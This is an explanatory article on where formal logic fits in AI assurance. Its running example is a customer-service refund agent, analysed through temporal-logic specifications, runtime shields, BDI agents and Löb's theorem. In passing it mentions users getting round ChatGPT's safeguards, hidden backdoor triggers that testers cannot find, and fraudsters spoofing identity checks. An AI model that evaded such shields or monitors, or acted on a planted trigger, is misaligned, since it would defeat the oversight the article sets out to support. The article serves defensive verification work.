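# Where formal logic belongs in AI assurance: inside the agent or in the designer's analysis

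## Logic, specifications and guarantees for learned systems

Formal logic is the study of valid reasoning using artificial languages with exact rules. For more than half a century, computer scientists have used it to state what a program must do and to prove that the program does it. AI assurance is the work of finding good grounds for believing that an AI system will behave as its makers and users need. The two subjects overlap when an AI system acts in the world, for instance by moving money or steering a car, and someone wants to know beforehand what it will never do.

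An agent can use logical rules to decide what to do. Designers can also use logic to describe an agent and prove things about it, whether or not the agent itself contains any. Both uses developed around programs that people wrote line by line. Many AI systems now learn their behaviour from data instead, which makes it harder to say exactly what a proof is about.

### What a formal logic is

A logic typically has a language, a semantics and a deductive system (*Classical Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2000). The language is a set of symbols and a grammar that determines which strings are sentences. The semantics defines the conditions under which each sentence is true. The deductive system is a set of rules for deriving sentences from others by their form alone. For example, one standard rule derives "B" from "A → B" and "A". Given "refund → verified" (if the agent paid a refund,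 it had verified the customer) and "refund" (the agent paid a refund), we can use this rule to derive "verified". A computer can apply the rule without information about what "refund" means.

Inference rules that match only the form of statements don't necessarily preserve truth. A deductive system is sound if no derivation leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and complete if its rules can derive everything that follows from the premises. Soundness matters more for assurance, because an incomplete verification tool may waste time by failing to find a proof that exists, whereas an unsound one may certify a system that violates its specification. Soundness does not guarantee that the premises are true. If the shop's log wrongly records that every refund followed an identity check, valid deductions from the log can yield false conclusions.

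### Why learned systems are hard to assure

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) points out that in most traditional uses of formal methods, engineers know precisely what system they are verifying, such as a C program or a circuit in a hardware description language. A learned policy is a mapping from observations to actions, usually a neural network, that is produced by training, so no human wrote its decision rule. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) makes a rough comparison between a deep network and a tangle of if-then-else statements that no programmer would be likely to write, and notes that a machine-made model need not be readable. The encyclopedia entry *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) adds that there is no obvious way to characterise what machine learning produces as a set of declarative statements. A reviewer therefore cannot search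 the network for the line that forbids unverified refunds.

The running example is the rule that a shop's customer-service agent may pay a refund only after checking the customer's identity. The agent is a large language model that reads customers' messages and acts by calling software tools, one of which pays refunds. *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division has added such agents to its customer-service product. *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test of tool-using agents, has a very similar rule in its retail policy, which tells the agent to look the customer up by email, or by name and zip code, even when the customer has already supplied a user ID.

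In benchmarks of this family, the rule exists only as English text in the model's instructions. According to *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), some tools carry out any well-formed call, including calls the policy forbids, so compliance depends on the model applying every relevant rule before every change it makes. If the model misses a rule, the tool can pay out money without showing an error message. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which lists a refund without an identity check as an example of procedural failure, found that prompt instructions were still not enough for frontier models.

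Everyone should test their agents, but tests cover only a sample of the situations an agent will face. The retail part of τ-bench's successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), has 115 tasks set in a database of 500 users and 1,000 orders, while real customers can type anything, in any order, and some of them want to cheat. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) recall in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. They also mention a worse case, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model and testers cannot feasibly find it unless they already know what it is.

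### The refund rule in temporal logic

Ordinary logic describes a single state of affairs, but the refund rule is about order in time. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) took a logic that philosophers had developed for tensed language and adapted it to computer programs. He treated an execution as a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, in which a permitted transition leads from each state to the next. Such a sequence, together with the actions taken, is called a trace. The logic that grew out of his work is called linear temporal logic (LTL). A specification is a precise statement, in LTL or another formal language, of what a system must or must not do.

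LTL starts from basic propositions that are true or false at each step of a trace. Let one step be one message or one tool call. "Refund" is true at a step where the agent pays a refund, and "verified" is true from the step at which an identity check succeeds. The rule is then

¬refund W verified

The sign ¬ means "not", and W means "weak until". "A W B" holds on a trace if A holds at every step before B first becomes true, or forever if B never does. So the formula means that no refund happens before verification, and that none happens at all without it.

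The rule deliberately uses the weak until. With LTL's strong until, written U, the rule "¬refund U verified" would also require verification to happen eventually. An agent would then break the rule whenever a caller failed the check and hung up, even though the agent was not at fault.

Formalizing the rule exposes choices that the English sentence leaves implicit. The formula allows a refund in the same step where "verified" first becomes true, which is harmless if each step contains at most one tool call, as the policy in *τ-bench* requires. After that step the formula forbids nothing, so one successful check would permit refunds on anyone's orders. *τ-bench* limits each conversation to one customer and tells the agent to refuse requests about anyone else. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) formalize a related rule, on access to order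 details, with a stricter condition: the customer lookup must have succeeded, the order must exist, and the customer found must own the order.

An agent that never does anything would obey the refund rule perfectly. The newsletter Computer Things makes the general point that a system which just sits there satisfies its safety requirements. The shop therefore needs a second rule, that every request is eventually answered:

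G(request → F answered)

F, "finally", means that something is true now or at some later step. G, "globally", means that it is true now and at every later step. The arrow is the ordinary "if … then". Pnueli called this pattern responsiveness. In his example an operating system must grant its users' requests, but here a refusal also counts as an answer.

| Conversation | ¬refund W verified | ¬refund U verified | G(request → F answered) |
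|---|---|---|---|
| Customer asks, check succeeds, agent refunds and confirms | holds | holds | holds |
| Customer asks, agent refunds and confirms, check succeeds afterwards | fails | fails | holds |
| Customer asks, check fails, agent declines | holds | fails | holds |
| Customer asks, agent never replies | holds | fails | fails |

### Safety and liveness

The two rules are violated in different ways. If the agent refunds an unverified customer at step seven, the first seven steps are enough to establish a breach, and no later identity check can undo it. Such requirements are safety properties. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) identifies a property with the set of infinite traces that satisfy it. It is a safety property if every trace outside the set begins with a finite stretch whose continuations all lie outside the set too. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) calls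 this stretch a bad prefix.

The answering rule has no bad prefix, because however long the customer has waited, the reply could still come at the next step. Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property as one for which every finite stretch has at least one continuation that satisfies the property. (They make a terminating run infinite by repeating its last state, so a conversation that closes without a reply does violate the rule, but an observer has to know that it has closed.) Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property. If every request must get an answer within ten steps, a request followed by ten silent steps is a bad prefix.

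Many requirements belong to neither class, but Alpern and Schneider proved that each one combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, the strong until formula "¬refund U verified" is equivalent to the refund rule plus "F verified". An engineer can therefore always split a requirement and ask separately what could ensure each part.

"Safety" in this technical sense is narrower than in "AI safety". Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, say they use the word in the broad sense, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour. Lives may depend on a liveness property, such as an ambulance dispatcher's duty to respond, while some safety properties may be trivial.

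### What a guarantee asserts

A formal verification tool needs three inputs, which Seshia and colleagues list as a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to verify. It returns yes, or it returns no, typically with a counterexample in the form of a trace that breaks the property. With S for the system, E for the environment model and P for the property, a guarantee has the form

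E, S ⊨ P

which reads: if the environment behaves as E describes, every trace of S satisfies P. The guarantee is a conditional, and a proof establishes the whole conditional without establishing E. For the refund agent, E might allow customers to send any message whatever but assume that money leaves the shop only through the refund tool. If a forgotten web form also pays refunds, the theorem remains true and the shop still loses money. The components and assumptions that must be right for a guarantee to hold make up its trusted base, and whether they are right is a question about the world that logic alone cannot settle.

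A short proof can establish a claim about every trace. Suppose a program sits between the language model and the tools and stores one bit, v. The bit starts at 0, a successful identity check sets it to 1, and nothing resets it. The program executes a refund only when v is 1. We can prove that no refund has ever happened while v was 0. This is true at the start because nothing has happened yet. Every possible step keeps it true, because messages and identity checks pay no money and a refund can occur only when v is already 1. Pnueli gives the general principle that a property holds throughout if it holds initially and every permitted transition preserves it. The proof therefore covers infinitely many conversations, including hostile ones.

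Without the short program, the same proof needs the premise that the network itself never issues a refund call while v is 0, in any conversation a customer could have with it. No one can establish that by inspecting the network's weights. Proving liveness instead requires finding a quantity, such as the number of tasks ahead of the customer's in a queue, that keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

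*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions, which is a claim of certainty. A weaker, probabilistic claim is that the chance of a trace violating P is at most some stated number, such as one in a million. This claim requires E to include how likely the various customers and tool failures are, not only which ones are possible. Dalrymple and colleagues put both kinds of claim on one scale and treat a proof as the case in which the bound on failure is zero, relative to the model of the world.

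A tested claim describes what happened in the test runs. When Kamath and colleagues ran two leading models of 2025 on retail and airline tasks without any enforcement, they measured policy conformance of 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. Using these figures to estimate the probability of conformance in service requires assuming that the test cases resemble what the agent will meet there.

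Even with that assumption, a clean test run provides only modest assurance. Suppose an agent completes 115 tasks without a violation, and the tasks are independent random draws from its future conversations. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)¹¹⁵. This falls below 5% when p exceeds about 2.6%, so the run rules out only rates above that, at 95% confidence. A shop with 10,000 such conversations a day could still see 260 violations. In practice, even this bound may not hold, because benchmark tasks are not random draws and fraudsters will look for the conversations that testers left out.

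### Four places for logic

Designers who want the refund agent to obey its two rules can put logic in any of four places:

- In the agent's own reasoning, the agent stores the rule as an explicit statement and draws inferences from it each time it chooses an action.
- In the learned model, engineers build the rule into the network or its training, so that it shapes the outputs directly.
- In a separate runtime checker, another program compares the agent's actions with the rule while the agent runs, and reports or blocks the offending ones.
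- In the designer's proof, people analyse a mathematical model of the whole system, usually before anyone deploys it, and the agent need never encounter the rule.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and concluded that no system gives formally grounded safety guarantees for a language-model agent's whole task. Narrower guarantees exist, and their value depends on what they cover and what they assume. For a system whose behaviour comes from training, we need to know which properties each placement of logic, inside the agent or in the designer's analysis, can establish with certainty, and which it can support only probabilistically or by testing. We also need to know what must be true of the environment for each claim to hold.

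## Logic the agent uses and logic the designer uses

The refund agent can store the formula ¬refund W verified as data and draw conclusions from it, or the designer can use the formula to analyze a program that contains no formulas. AI researchers worked out both approaches between the late 1950s and the late 1980s, and their accounts differ on what it takes for a machine to know something.

### Agents that reason from sentences

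In *Programs with Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1959) proposed a program called the advice taker. It would keep a list of premises in a formal language and draw immediate conclusions from them. Some conclusions would be imperative sentences, and the program would carry out the corresponding action whenever it deduced one. *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* retells one of his examples, getting to the airport, in which the solution is a kind of proof that certain actions will get someone there.

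An advice taker at the shop might store the rule

verified(c) ∧ owns(c, o) ∧ returned(o) → do(refund(o))

where ∧ means "and", c is a customer and o an order. Given verified(Ana), owns(Ana, 417) and returned(417), it deduces do(refund(417)) and pays. Without verified(Ana), this rule produces no payment.

McCarthy wanted people to be able to improve the program's behaviour just by making statements to it, with little knowledge of how it worked inside. The program can work out the consequences of declarative sentences for itself, and their meaning depends less on the order in which people supply them. He conceded, though, that a computer carries out a list of instructions faster.

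The same openness makes such an agent harder to assure. Suppose a manager adds the rule lost(o) → do(refund(o)), for parcels that never arrived. The agent can now pay a refund without checking anyone's identity, although the original rule is still in its memory. Adding a sentence that forbids refunds to unverified customers would not be enough to stop it. *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1990) explains that classical logic is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises also follows from any larger set. The agent would still deduce the order to pay, and its memory would also contain a contradiction. (McCarthy and others developed nonmonotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion, to capture common-sense reasoning.) A proof that this agent obeys the refund rule has to cover every sentence that anyone may later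 add.

In the same paper, McCarthy grades programs by how much logic they use. Machines like thermostats are at the lowest level. They store no sentences, although he thought it useful to ascribe beliefs to them, such as "the room is too cold". Programs at the second level store sentences but reach conclusions by ad hoc rules, so adding a true sentence may even stop them from working properly. Programs at the third level apply real deduction and are more general, but he reported that they often generate many useless conclusions before the one required. The highest level is a store of general facts that any program could use, which was still only a goal in 1990.

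### Logic as a tool of analysis

McCarthy also defended logic for programs that do not reason with it. According to *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence*, he held that formalising a problem helps people understand the reasoning it requires, even if the finished program proves no theorems. He further claimed that nobody could implement the reasoning without such a formal account. The encyclopedia calls this claim controversial and contrasts it with machine learning. The stronger claim now looks weak, since engineers train models to handle refund conversations without first formalising the reasoning involved. The weaker claim is easier to defend. Writing the refund rule in LTL brought out the question of whose orders one identity check should unlock, which matters however the agent is built.

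Robert Moore, in *The Role Of Logic In Artificial Intelligence*, lists three ways logic can be used in the field: as an analytical tool, as a formalism for representing knowledge and reasoning with it, and as a programming language. The advice taker represents knowledge in logic and reasons with it. Prolog is an example of the third use, since a Prolog program is a list of if-then clauses that the computer runs by searching for a proof. Using logic for analysis requires no logic in the machine. *The Role(s) of Logic in Artificial Intelligence*, another survey, considers analysis the more important use.

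Doyle (1986) argued in *How To Frame It* that using logic to specify how an agent should behave "in no way commits one" to using logical languages or operations inside it. An engineer who writes ¬refund W verified (no refund before verification) has not yet decided whether the agent will be a theorem prover, a neural network or a clerk following a checklist.

### Knowledge without stored sentences

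If the agent need not contain sentences, the designer needs another way to explain what its internal states mean. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) contrasts two approaches. On the interpreted-symbolic-structure approach, a machine knows a fact if its state encodes the fact as a sentence, or if the fact follows from encoded sentences by the rules of a suitable logic. On the situated-automata approach, knowledge is a relation between the states of a machine and the states of its environment over time. Logic is then a metalanguage, which an analyst uses to describe the machine.

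*What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) gives the situated-automata definition in its standard form. A global state consists of the state of the environment and the local state of every component. A global state is possible if it occurs in some run of the system. A machine in local state s knows P if P holds in every possible global state in which its local state is s.

Whatever a machine knows in this sense is true, because the actual global state is among those the definition ranges over. The machine also knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) observe in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* that the definition satisfies S5, a standard logic of knowledge, without the machine having to store formulas. In S5, anyone who does not know P knows that they do not know it. Few people meet this standard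 but a thermostat does, so this use of "knows" goes well beyond the word's ordinary meaning.

Fagin and his co-authors call this notion of knowledge external and remark that a process cannot answer questions based on what it knows in this sense. Finding out whether a component knows P requires surveying all the possible global states, and the component has access only to its own local state. If a dashboard warning light comes on only when the tank is nearly empty, then the lit light knows in this sense that fuel is low, but it cannot answer a driver's questions about the fuel. The notion is for the designer, who can use it to work out what the rest of the car may safely do when the light is on. If the refund agent has to explain to a customer why it refused to pay, external knowledge is not enough, and the agent needs either a stored sentence or a trained ability to produce the explanation.

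The refund agent can store a sentence without having the corresponding external knowledge. If a fraudster gets the program to record verified(Ana), every deduction from that sentence may be valid even though no check has taken place. The agent can also have external knowledge of a check without storing a sentence about it. A guarantee against unverified refunds requires external knowledge, which, unlike a stored sentence, rules out the case where the agent pays and nobody has checked.

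What a machine knows depends on which global states are possible, which in turn depends on assumptions about the system. Fagin and colleagues show how delicate these assumptions are with an example of two robots, Alice and Bob. Alice does not know whether p is true, but she knows that if p is true, Bob knows it, and that if p is false, Bob does not know that. This state of knowledge is impossible if p is a fact about the weather, the robots first observe and then exchange honest messages, and they forget nothing. If p were false, Bob could tell Alice "I don't know p", and she would conclude that p is false. They would then have learned something about the weather just by talking, although neither had any knowledge of it, which the assumptions rule out. So p must be true. Since the same argument works wherever Alice has the same information, she would know that p is true, which contradicts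 the description of what she knows.

But let p be "the line between us is working". Alice sends "Hello" and Bob receives it. Bob now knows p, but Alice doesn't, because she has had no reply. If the line had been down, Bob could not have known whether it was broken or Alice had sent nothing. So Alice is in the state that seemed impossible. The argument fails because in this case p affects which messages can arrive, so Bob could not have sent his reply if p had been false.

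### Compiling rules into a circuit

The situated-automata researchers also used their definition to build machines. In a 1989 paper reprinted in Rosenschein and Kaelbling's *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (1990), Rosenschein explains that deriving facts from a database of premises often takes too long for a machine that must react continuously and quickly. His compiler, RULER, does the deduction beforehand and outputs a circuit that updates its state in constant time.

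A 1994 survey page, *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, quotes Kaelbling's example of how this works. The programmer gives the compiler the meaning of an input ("whenever bit 1 is on, it is raining"), a static fact ("whenever it is raining, the ground is wet") and a rule about change (wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out). The programmer also states what the output should mean: if the output bit is on, the ground is wet. To complete the example, suppose that whenever a second input is off, the sun is not out.

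RULER works backwards from the desired conclusion, looking for ways to prove that the ground will be wet at the next tick of the clock. There are two here. If the rain bit is on, it is raining, so the ground is wet. If the ground was wet at the previous tick and the sun has not come out, it is still wet. Either proof is enough, so the resulting circuit computes

wet := rain or (wet and not sun)

The output bit starts at 0. The circuit contains an "or", an "and", a "not" and one bit of memory, but no sentence about rain. But by the external definition, whenever the output bit is on, it knows that the ground is wet, and we can prove this by induction over clock ticks, as with the refund program. When the bit is off, the ground may still be wet, since someone may have used a hose.

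The 1990 report explains that if RULER stops searching early, the circuit is still correct but may carry less information. Without the second proof, for example, the bit would turn off as soon as the rain stopped. An incomplete search does not make the circuit incorrect as long as the deduction is sound.

The guarantee depends on the programmer's description of the world. If someone builds a roof over the ground, rain no longer wets it and the bit becomes unreliable, even though the circuit hasn't changed. An advice taker could simply be told about the roof, but with the circuit someone has to change the rules and compile again. There is also little evidence that the method works in practice. The researchers ran RULER only on several small examples of tracking and aggregating objects, and reported that a programmer could easily write rules that made the search explode. In *Representation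 and Learning in Situated Agents*, Kaelbling (1993) argued that symbolic representations are in many cases inefficient and hard to keep correct, but accepted that they are sometimes preferable.

### A register that means "identity checked"

The short program from the previous section stores one bit, v, which starts at 0 and becomes 1 when an identity check succeeds. Only two facts matter for the refund rule, whether a check has succeeded and what v is, so there are four conceivable global states.

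| Has a check succeeded? | v | Possible without faults? | Possible if a fault can set v? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0 | yes | yes |
| yes | 1 | yes | yes |
| no | 1 | no | yes |
| yes | 0 | no | no |

If there are no faults, a check has succeeded in every possible state where v is 1. So when the register reads 1, it "knows", in the epistemic logic sense, that somebody passed the check.

Now suppose that a fault, such as a memory error or a maintenance script that writes straight to the store, can set the bit. Then v can be 1 when no check has succeeded, so the register no longer counts as knowing that one has, even though the program is unchanged. This is true even in a conversation where the customer passed the check and no fault occurred, because the definition covers every possible state with the same reading. When v is 0, the register still counts as knowing that no check has succeeded,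 because this fault can set the bit but never clear it.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein point out in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* that the information a state carries depends on constraints on the other parts of the system. The more tightly the designer constrains those parts, the more the designer can deduce from a given state. Suppose each successful check sets two registers to 1, and at most one of them can ever suffer a fault. If both read 1, a check must have succeeded, although neither reading would establish this alone. The designer recovers the guarantee by assuming that the two registers are never both faulty, and this assumption becomes part of the trusted base.

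Rosenschein and a visiting student, Michal Irani, extended the theory to probabilities, but Rosenschein and Kaelbling report an obstacle. A condition that is highly probable given the state of one component may be highly improbable given the states of others. If one in a million readings of v = 1 comes from a fault, v = 1 on its own makes a successful check almost certain. But if a complete log contains no identity check, a fault becomes the most likely explanation for the reading. A designer with certain knowledge can verify parts separately and then combine the results, but probable knowledge does not combine so simply. To address this, Irani and Rosenschein had the designer assert bounds on a probability given partial information about the agent's state.

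The definition also applies to a learned policy. For the language model in the refund agent, we can take the local state to be the text in front of it. If customers can type something that reaches the model in exactly the same form as the checking tool's success message, then the presence of that message in the text does not carry the information that a check succeeded. The message carries that information if tool results arrive through a channel that customers cannot write to. Even then, the model may pay a refund when the text contains no such message, because information in an agent's state affects its conduct only if something connects the two.

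### Self-trust and Löb's theorem

An agent that reasons in logic might try to apply it to its own reasoning. For example, an agent that acts only on proofs might want to build a successor of the same kind. To show that the successor's actions will be safe, it would like to argue that the successor acts only after proving an action safe, and that whatever the successor proves is true. But if both use the same proof system, the agent cannot prove that whatever the system proves is true. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

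Let T be a consistent theory, with axioms that a computer can list, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Since we can code formulas and proofs as numbers, T can express statements about its own proofs. Write □P for the arithmetical sentence "T proves P". The sentence □P → P then expresses trust in T on the matter of P: if T proves it, it is true. Löb's theorem is that

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

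So T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when T also proves P. If T could prove its own general soundness, it could prove the special case □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove the false sentence 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

The proof uses three facts about □. If T proves A, it also proves □A. T also proves both □(A → B) → (□A → □B) and □A → □□A. Kurt Gödel's method gives a self-referring sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P. Now assume that T proves □P → P.

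1. T proves L → (□L → P), so by the first two facts it proves □L → (□□L → □P).
2. T proves □L → □□L, so it also proves □L → □P.
3. Together with the assumption □P → P, this gives □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore □L.
5. From □L and □L → P, T proves P.

The designer of a theorem-proving agent can use a theory stronger than T to prove that the agent's proof system is sound. Mathematicians do the same when they use set theory to prove that every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, is true. The stronger theory cannot prove its own soundness either, so the designer has to assume it is sound.

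The theorem doesn't prevent ordinary verification. An agent using T could still prove that the one-bit refund program never pays before a check, because that claim is about one program rather than everything T can prove. The agent could also approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory whose soundness T can prove, but a long line of successors would then need weaker and weaker theories.

### Why MIRI studied logical agents

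The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied how to align smarter-than-human AI with human interests, worked on such problems. In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had twelve anonymous reviewers assess recent MIRI papers, including one on self-reference in a theorem prover. One reviewer expected real agents to reason heuristically and use logic when it is useful, and doubted that the problem would matter to such agents.

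Replying for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed that practical advanced AI systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based". MIRI used logic because it was the main tool mathematicians had for representing and manipulating claims such as "this program outputs 7". That made it the simplest setting in which to study reasoners who cannot work out every consequence of what they know. He said MIRI was in no way aiming to build real AI systems out of theorem provers that reason about themselves.

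The disagreement was over how far these results apply to other kinds of agent. Soares argued that a heuristic that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work too well either, and he noted that the self-referential construction behind the results is not specific to logic-based systems. A reviewer suggested that the problem probably disappears for agents that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability from the kind of evidence people use. Soares agreed with most of this, adding that humans more or less manage to trust themselves, and said MIRI was trying to turn that intuition into a theory. Another reviewer proposed adding axioms that give an agent a fixed, finite amount of self-trust. Soares thought this helped in a sense but didn't solve the underlying problem.

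Löb's theorem strictly limits agents that act only on what they can prove. The refund agent's decisions come from a trained network rather than from proofs, so the theorem is at most a source of analogies for agents like it.

### Three questions to ask of any formula

Calling logic "inside" or "outside" the agent is too coarse for a system in which one program checks another. It is more precise to ask three separate questions about a formula:

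- Who holds it: the agent, a separate program or only the designer?
- When does someone or something evaluate it: before deployment, or while the agent runs?
- Can the result alter an action?

| Arrangement | Who holds the formula | When evaluated | Can it alter an action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice taker | The agent | During the run | Yes, the agent acts on what it deduces |
| RULER | The designer | Before the run | Only through the circuit it produces |
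| Proof about a finished design | The designer | Before the run | No, though a failed proof may stop deployment |
| Runtime monitor that only reports | A separate program | During the run | No |
| Shield | A separate program | During the run | Yes, it blocks or replaces actions |

A shield is a component that designers compute from a specification and an environment model. It blocks or replaces any action that would leave no way to ensure safety. The one-bit program between the language model and the refund tool is a very simple shield. Suppose the model calls for a refund on order 417 while v is 0. The program tests v, withholds the call and returns a refusal. If the customer then passes the identity check, v becomes 1, and the same call goes through.

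A shield is the designer's logic evaluated at run time. The designers chose the formula and proved beforehand that the program enforces it. During the run, the program applies the formula to calls that no designer foresaw, and the language model may never have processed the formula. This shield stores only a bit and a test and, like RULER's circuit, does not store the formula as text.

The proof needs v = 1 to hold only when a check has succeeded, which is external knowledge in the register. It does not need the network to have such knowledge, provided that every refund call passes through the program. This shield cannot enforce the shop's other rule, G(request → F answered), because withholding a refund does not make the network write a reply.

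## BDI agents: decisions from explicit beliefs, goals and plans

A BDI agent stores its beliefs, goals and plans as explicit data. It acts by looking up a suitable plan, without proving that the action is right. This places it between the advice taker, which had to deduce each action from the premises in its memory, and RULER, whose circuits contained no sentences. Engineers can read the reasons for a BDI agent's choice in the stored data, and a model checker can examine its choices before it runs.

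### From a theory of intention to programming languages

BDI stands for beliefs, desires and intentions. In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Bratman described people as planning agents, who settle on a course of action and mostly stick to it instead of reconsidering at each moment. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, define the three terms as computer scientists use them. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are the outcomes it would like to bring about, which may conflict. Intentions are the desires it has chosen to pursue, which must be consistent. A refund agent may want both to please every customer and to save the shop money, but it can't intend both to refund order 417 and to refuse the refund.

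Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff formalised this picture in their BDI logic, which adds operators for belief, desire and intention to a temporal logic. In it, "the agent believes P" is true when P holds in every possible world that fits the agent's beliefs. Fisher, Dennis and Webster write in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that the BDI approach uses a standard logic called KD45 for belief. KD45 requires beliefs to be consistent but allows them to be false, whereas anything a machine knows in the external sense of the last section must be true.

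BDI programming languages implement the kind of agents that BDI logics describe. Most of these languages descend from AgentSpeak, which Rao introduced in 1996. Jason implements AgentSpeak, and Gwendolen builds on Jason for agents that engineers intend to verify. GOAL is a related language whose rules pick the next action based on the agent's current beliefs and goals. In all of these languages, a belief is an entry in a database or something the program can derive from the entries.

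A theorem of BDI logic does not by itself prove anything about a particular program. *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues, 2006) calls the link between such logics and real systems "informal at best", because there is in general no systematic way to say which possible worlds correspond to a given program. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) avoids the problem by giving the operators a more modest meaning. An agent believes P if its query procedure finds P in its beliefs, and intends P if P is one of its goals and it has selected a plan for it. The paper's language cannot express one agent's beliefs about another's, but every statement in it has a definite truth value in each state of the program.

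### One refund, step by step

Here is a small refund agent in the style of Gwendolen:

```
+requested(C, O) : { True }           <- +!refund(C, O);
+check_passed(C) : { True }           <- +verified(C);
+!refund(C, O)   : { ~B verified(C) } <- check_identity(C);
+!refund(C, O)   : { B verified(C) }  <- pay(C, O), +refund(C, O);
```

Each line is a plan with three parts, which Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, call the trigger, the guard and the body. The trigger is an event, such as a new belief (+) or a new goal (+!). The guard is a condition on what the agent believes (B) or does not believe (~B), and the body is a list of things to do. Capital letters are variables, so Ana becomes "ana". The fourth plan is the shop's refund rule, with verified(C) as its condition. (A real agent would also check that the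 order belongs to the customer.)

Suppose Ana asks for a refund on order 417. The agent then goes through a cycle:

1. It updates its beliefs. Other software turns inputs from the outside world into logical statements, called percepts. Ana's message arrives as requested(ana, 417), and the agent adds it to its beliefs.
2. It selects an event to deal with, in this case the new belief.
3. It finds the plans whose trigger matches the event and whose guard it believes. Only the first plan qualifies.
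4. It adopts an intention by choosing one of these plans and putting the body on its list of things to do.
5. It acts by carrying out the next item on the list, which here gives it the goal refund(ana, 417).

The new goal is the next event. The agent does not yet believe verified(ana), so the third plan applies and the agent calls the identity tool. When the tool returns success, the second plan adds verified(ana) to the beliefs. The guard of the fourth plan now holds, and the agent pays. The details vary between languages, but Agiollo and Omicini describe a more general cycle in which one function revises beliefs, another generates options, and a filter keeps the achievable ones.

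The last item in the fourth plan, +refund(C, O), adds the belief that the refund has been made. A Gwendolen agent keeps trying its plans for a goal of this kind until it believes that it has achieved the goal, so without this item it would pay Ana again and again. The item makes the agent stop after one payment, even if the bank has rejected the transfer. The third plan has a similar weakness. Unless someone writes a plan for giving up, if Ana keeps failing the check, the agent will keep repeating it and never answer her, which breaks the shop's rule that every request eventually gets an answer.

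A false belief can make the agent pay when it should not. Suppose a fraudster asks for Ana's refund, the identity tool times out, and the software that produces percepts reports a pass by default. The agent receives check_passed(ana), adds the belief verified(ana), finds that the fourth plan's guard holds, and pays. It has followed its plans correctly, but the shop has paid a refund without a successful identity check.

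### Checking the agent's own code

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a model checker for BDI programs. It checks the agent's actual code, whereas most model checkers need an abstract model of the program, which may differ from the program itself. AJPF runs the code in a special version of the Java virtual machine, the software that executes Java programs. This version saves the program's state wherever the run could go more than one way, and later returns to try the alternatives. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) point out in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* that this checking happens offline, so it doesn't slow the agent down in use.

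To check the refund agent, engineers replace the customers and the tools with a stub. Whenever the agent requests percepts, the stub randomly supplies or withholds each one. AJPF explores both outcomes of each random choice, so two possible percepts, requested(ana, 417) and check_passed(ana), give four combinations per request. AJPF normally tests the property at the end of each reasoning cycle. If it finds a violation, it returns that run as a counterexample. If it reaches a state it has already visited, it returns to the last choice it has not fully explored. If it explores every choice without finding a violation, the property holds for every sequence of percepts that the stub can produce.

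One property we might check is

G(A pay(ana, 417) → B verified(ana))

where A means that this was the agent's most recent action on its environment. In words, whenever it pays, it believes the customer is verified. The program above satisfies this, because only the fourth plan pays, its guard requires the belief, and no plan removes the belief. If a manager added the lost-parcels rule from the last section as a fifth plan, AJPF would find a run in which the agent pays without believing verified(ana). The proof covers one set of plans, and engineers must repeat it when the set changes.

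The shop cares about a different property: whenever the agent pays, the customer *is* verified. That needs a further premise,

G(B verified(ana) → verified(ana))

where the second "verified(ana)" is a fact about the world. AJPF cannot establish this premise, since the stub hands out check_passed(ana) whether or not anyone has passed a check. The premise amounts to saying that the belief carries external knowledge, and the timeout shows how it can fail.

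Dennis and colleagues recommend writing such premises down as formulas, so that users can see what a guarantee depends on. In their example, a robot searches a 3 × 3 grid for a person trapped after an earthquake. With AJPF they proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that it really finds the person, they added three assumptions: the robot believes it sees a human exactly when they are in the same square, it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, and the person does not move. An automatic prover then derived the conclusion. The proof fails without the third assumption, because the person could keep moving to squares that the robot has left.

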